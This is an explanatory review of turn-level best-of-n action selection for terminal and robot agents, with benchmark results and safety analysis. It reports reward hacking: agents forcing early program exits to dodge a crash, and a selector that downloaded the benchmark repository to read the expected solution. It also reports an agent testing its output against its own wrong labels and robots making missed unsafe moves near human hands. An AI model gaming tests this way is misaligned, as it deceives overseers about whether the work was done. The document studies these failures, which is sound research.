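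Selecting at every step can make a harmful plan much more likely, even with moderate numbers. Suppose the plan takes six steps, and the base model takes each with probability 10% if it has taken the ones before. It then completes the plan once in a million attempts on average. If a selector wrongly scores each step as progress and picks it whenever it appears among eight candidates, the probability of each step rises to 57%, and the agent completes the plan 3.4% of the time.

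Beirami and colleagues prove a related result for text selected block by block. The KL divergence from the base model is at most the average number of blocks times (log n − (n − 1)/n). The same argument applies to turns. At n = 8, each turn can add at most 1.2 nats, so 34 turns allow up to 41 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need more than a billion billion answers to reach that divergence.

These are worst cases. A selector whose scores don't depend on whether a step is harmful leaves the probability of harm unchanged, and one that scores harmful steps lower reduces it. Harms that take only one action, such as deleting a database, also have a much lower limit. If the chance that a proposed action is harmful is at most ε at every turn, the chance of carrying one out over T turns is at most n·T·ε. With ε of one in a million, n = 8 and 40 turns, that is about one in 3,100. However, ε has to be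 a valid limit in every situation the agent reaches, and selection may lead the agent into situations that the base model seldom reaches and where nobody has measured ε.

The same multiplication makes turn-level selection attractive. Zainullina and colleagues note that an agent that makes the right decision 80% of the time may rarely finish a long task. If it can't recover from mistakes, it completes 20 steps only 1.2% of the time. A perfect selector would raise this to 4.5% by choosing among four complete attempts, or to 97% by choosing among four actions at every turn.

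### When choosing actions helps

Real selectors make mistakes, but they still help under an exact condition. Let V be the chance that the base model, continuing alone from the present situation, completes the task. Let Q(a) be that chance if the next action is a and the base model continues alone afterwards. The advantage of action a is Q(a) − V. The base model's own actions have an average advantage of zero.

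Now follow V through an attempt in which a selector chooses the actions. V starts at the base model's success rate, V₀. Each action changes it by that action's advantage on average, and it ends at 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Therefore

success rate with selection = V₀ + average total advantage of the chosen actions.

Bhandari and colleagues prove a version in which later rewards count for less. Selection improves the success rate exactly when the chosen actions are better than the base model's, averaged over the situations the agent reaches with selection. The selector needn't find the best candidate. If the base model's actions lead to success 40% of the time, the best of four candidates 60% and the selector's choice 50%, the selector still achieves half of the available gain. A selector that does worse than a random pick does harm that adds up over the turns.

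The condition is hard to check directly because nobody observes Q. It also concerns only success at the task, so an agent could meet the condition and still break more rules than before, unless breaking a rule counts as failure.

### A stronger model chooses the commands

Bhandari and colleagues tested turn-level selection on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, such as setting up a web server or repairing a compiler. Two open models, Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) and K2-Horizon (375 billion), proposed the commands. Two stronger models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, served as selectors. The selector was given the task, everything done so far and the candidate commands, but not the reasoning behind them. It was instructed to pick the candidate most likely to make genuine progress.

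The table gives the share of attempts that passed, with four attempts per task. The last column compares how much text the models generated per attempt at n = 8 with how much they generated at n = 1.

| Proposing model | Selector | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 8 | Output at n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 | 73.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 5.6 times |
| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek | 73.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 6.3 times |
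| Qwen3.6 | Kimi-K3 | 47.5% | 53.1% | 58.1% | 8.2 times |
| Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek | 47.5% | 52.5% | 52.2% | 8.7 times |

Bhandari and colleagues summarise the gains as 5–10%, but in percentage points they range from 2.8 to 10.7. Going from four candidates to eight helped in only one of the four pairings. For K2-Horizon, this may be partly because more attempts exceeded the eight-hour time limit with eight candidates.

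The agents also took about 40% fewer turns at n = 4 and about 50% fewer at n = 8. The selectors tended to pick commands that edited files or ran tests over ones that only read files, and they rarely repeated a command that had just failed. Far fewer attempts ran out of room for text with K2-Horizon, and fewer ended in a wrong submission with Qwen3.6.

A preference for visible progress can also cause failures. One task was to merge user data from three files and label the sources "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Five candidates wrote a script with these labels but didn't run it. Kimi-K3 chose a candidate that used "a", "b" and "c" because it would also run its script. The agent then tested the output against the same wrong labels, and Kimi-K3 accepted the submission because the test had passed. The attempt failed, although Qwen3.6 had passed this task in all four attempts without selection.

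Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each pass more than 80% of the tasks on their own, so a developer who wants only a high pass rate would probably do better to use one of them directly. A weaker selector might not help at all. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model on another set of terminal tasks. The model passed 50.0% alone. When it picked from its own candidates, it passed 49.3% with four per turn and 51.0% with eight. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol picked instead, the pass rates were 64.6% and 68.0%.

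The small model did better, at 54.8%, when it compared its eight candidates in pairs, which takes 28 comparisons per turn. Training it on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons raised this to 57.1%. According to a review by another OpenAI model, two thirds of its remaining clear errors concerned what a command would do or whether it could run, which the small model has to predict because it judges commands before they are carried out.

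### Did the agents cheat?

A selector that favours apparent progress might choose shortcuts that pass the tests without solving the task. Bhandari and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they had a judge model look for it in all 2,300 passing attempts. The judge could run commands and read the tests, the reference solution and the full record of each attempt. It flagged 4 of the 430 attempts made without selection (0.9%) and 13 of the 1,870 made with selection (0.7%). In three of these 17 attempts, the agent avoided a crash it was meant to fix by making the program exit early.

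Obvious shortcuts therefore can't explain much of the improvement. Selection produced 150 more passes than the base models' success rates would predict, and the judge flagged only 13 attempts in total. A smaller effect is harder to rule out with so few cases. By a rough calculation, the rate of cheating could be anywhere from a quarter of the original rate to slightly more than double it.

The result also depends on the judge, which was a later version of one of the selectors, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The judge may therefore miss the same shortcuts as that selector. It flagged similar numbers of attempts with Kimi-K3 as selector (7) and with DeepSeek (6), which is mildly reassuring. But Bhandari and colleagues report no human review of the attempts it cleared, so we don't know what share of shortcuts it missed.

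In one flagged case, on an ambiguous task, the selector chose a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing commands that downloaded the repository and read the solution. A selector stronger than the proposing model may be better at recognising a shortcut, but also at seeing that it could lead to the expected answer. The experiment doesn't show how often a selector of equal or lower ability would choose shortcuts.

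The judge reviewed only passing attempts, so the 17 cases leave out failed shortcuts and any damage done along the way. The judge separately checked 360 attempts for 28 kinds of bad behaviour and found no statistically clear change in risky actions taken without approval. Terminal-Bench only records whether the agent completed the task.

### Robots with a flawed simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured safety as well as success in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The 60 simulated tasks came from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark, in which a robot arm must handle objects correctly and avoid obstacles and human hands.

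The selection works as follows:

1. The model proposes n short sequences of movements.
2. A simulator predicts the first five steps of each.
3. Each sequence gets a score of 0.5·safety + 0.5·task progress. Predicted rule violations lower the safety part, and moving towards, grasping, lifting or placing the right object raises the progress part.
4. The robot carries out five steps of the highest-scoring sequence, and the process starts again.

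An episode can last 200 steps and so involve up to 40 choices. The researchers gave the predicting simulator one of three errors: random noise of about 10 cm in the predicted object positions, an arm that responds too weakly to commands, or an arm that responds too strongly. The robot's actual movements took place in the accurate simulator. Each row of the table covers 600 episodes.

| Simulator used for selection | n | Completed safely | Any violation |
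|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| noisy positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, selection with a flawed simulator did no harm, but most of the safety improvement disappeared. Violations fell by 5.8 percentage points with the accurate simulator and by an average of 1.2 with the flawed ones.

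Results on some groups of tasks got worse as n grew. On the hardest tasks near human hands, when the predictions overestimated the arm's strength, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The pattern remained when the researchers counted 18 episodes per task instead of ten. They chose these groups after seeing the results, so the data show that reversals can happen but not how common they are. The selected actions' predicted scores also fell on the tasks near human hands, so this isn't a clean case of the score rising while true quality falls.

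Khattar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unsafe choice. In an accepted unsafe choice, the simulator predicts the violation, but a high progress score outweighs it. This can happen even with perfect predictions because the scores are combined in a weighted sum. In a missed unsafe choice, the simulator wrongly predicts no violation. Discarding every action with a predicted violation would prevent the first kind but not the second.

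Missed unsafe choices became more common as n increased. For noisy positions, the researchers took saved decisions, discarded the actions that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and ranked the rest by progress. The number of unsafe actions selected rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Part of this rise may be due to the count including every decision at n = 75 but leaving out 268 at n = 5 that had no action that looked safe. The other two errors give cleaner evidence. Among the actions the robot carried out, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* describes the same mechanism for text.

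Soft selection, which sometimes picks a candidate other than the top-scoring one, helped a little. At its best settings, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2% with the weak arm, from 9.5% to 7.2% with the strong arm and from 9.8% to 8.2% with noisy positions. Safe completion rose by 4.3, 4.4 and 1.3 points, respectively. The best setting differed for each error, and the researchers chose it from four using the same tasks they report, so chance probably inflates these gains. With the weak arm, soft selection reached 53.0% safe completion, more than ordinary best-of-n with the accurate simulator. Chance may explain that too, or predictions of only five steps may be a poor guide to a whole task even when they are accurate.

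The researchers also tried learning new weights for safety and progress from saved decisions. For noisy positions, the best safety weight was zero because the safety predictions were so unreliable. Safe completion rose by 2.2 points and violations by 0.7.

### Why the two results differ

Both the terminal and robot experiments found a higher average success rate, though the terminal result looks like a success for turn-level selection and the robot result like a warning. The clearest difference is that the robot study also counted violations in every episode. In the terminal experiment, the pass rate could have risen even if the agents had also deleted more files they shouldn't have touched.

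The selectors also failed in different ways. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek read the whole history and reasoned about what the task still required. The robot's simulator looked five steps ahead, and the researchers had deliberately given it an error that recurred throughout the task. This experiment shows what such an error can do, but not how often real robots' simulators have one. A developer also can't assume that a general-purpose model would do better with a robot. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) trains a special verifier for robots and other embodied agents. The verifier gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each proposed action and averages them.

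Pool size may also matter. Choosing the highest of 75 numerical scores is much more likely to select a candidate the scorer has mistakenly overrated than choosing from a list of eight commands. No one has yet tested 75 candidates per turn on Terminal-Bench, where going from four to eight brought little improvement.

A terminal agent can often repair a bad command on the next turn, but a robot can't undo hitting someone's hand. Turn-level selection is most useful for irreversible actions, which are also the ones where a missed danger does the most harm. Kang and colleagues say their results don't establish that the chosen commands are safe. They advise developers to keep restricted permissions, isolated environments and human approval for sensitive or irreversible actions.
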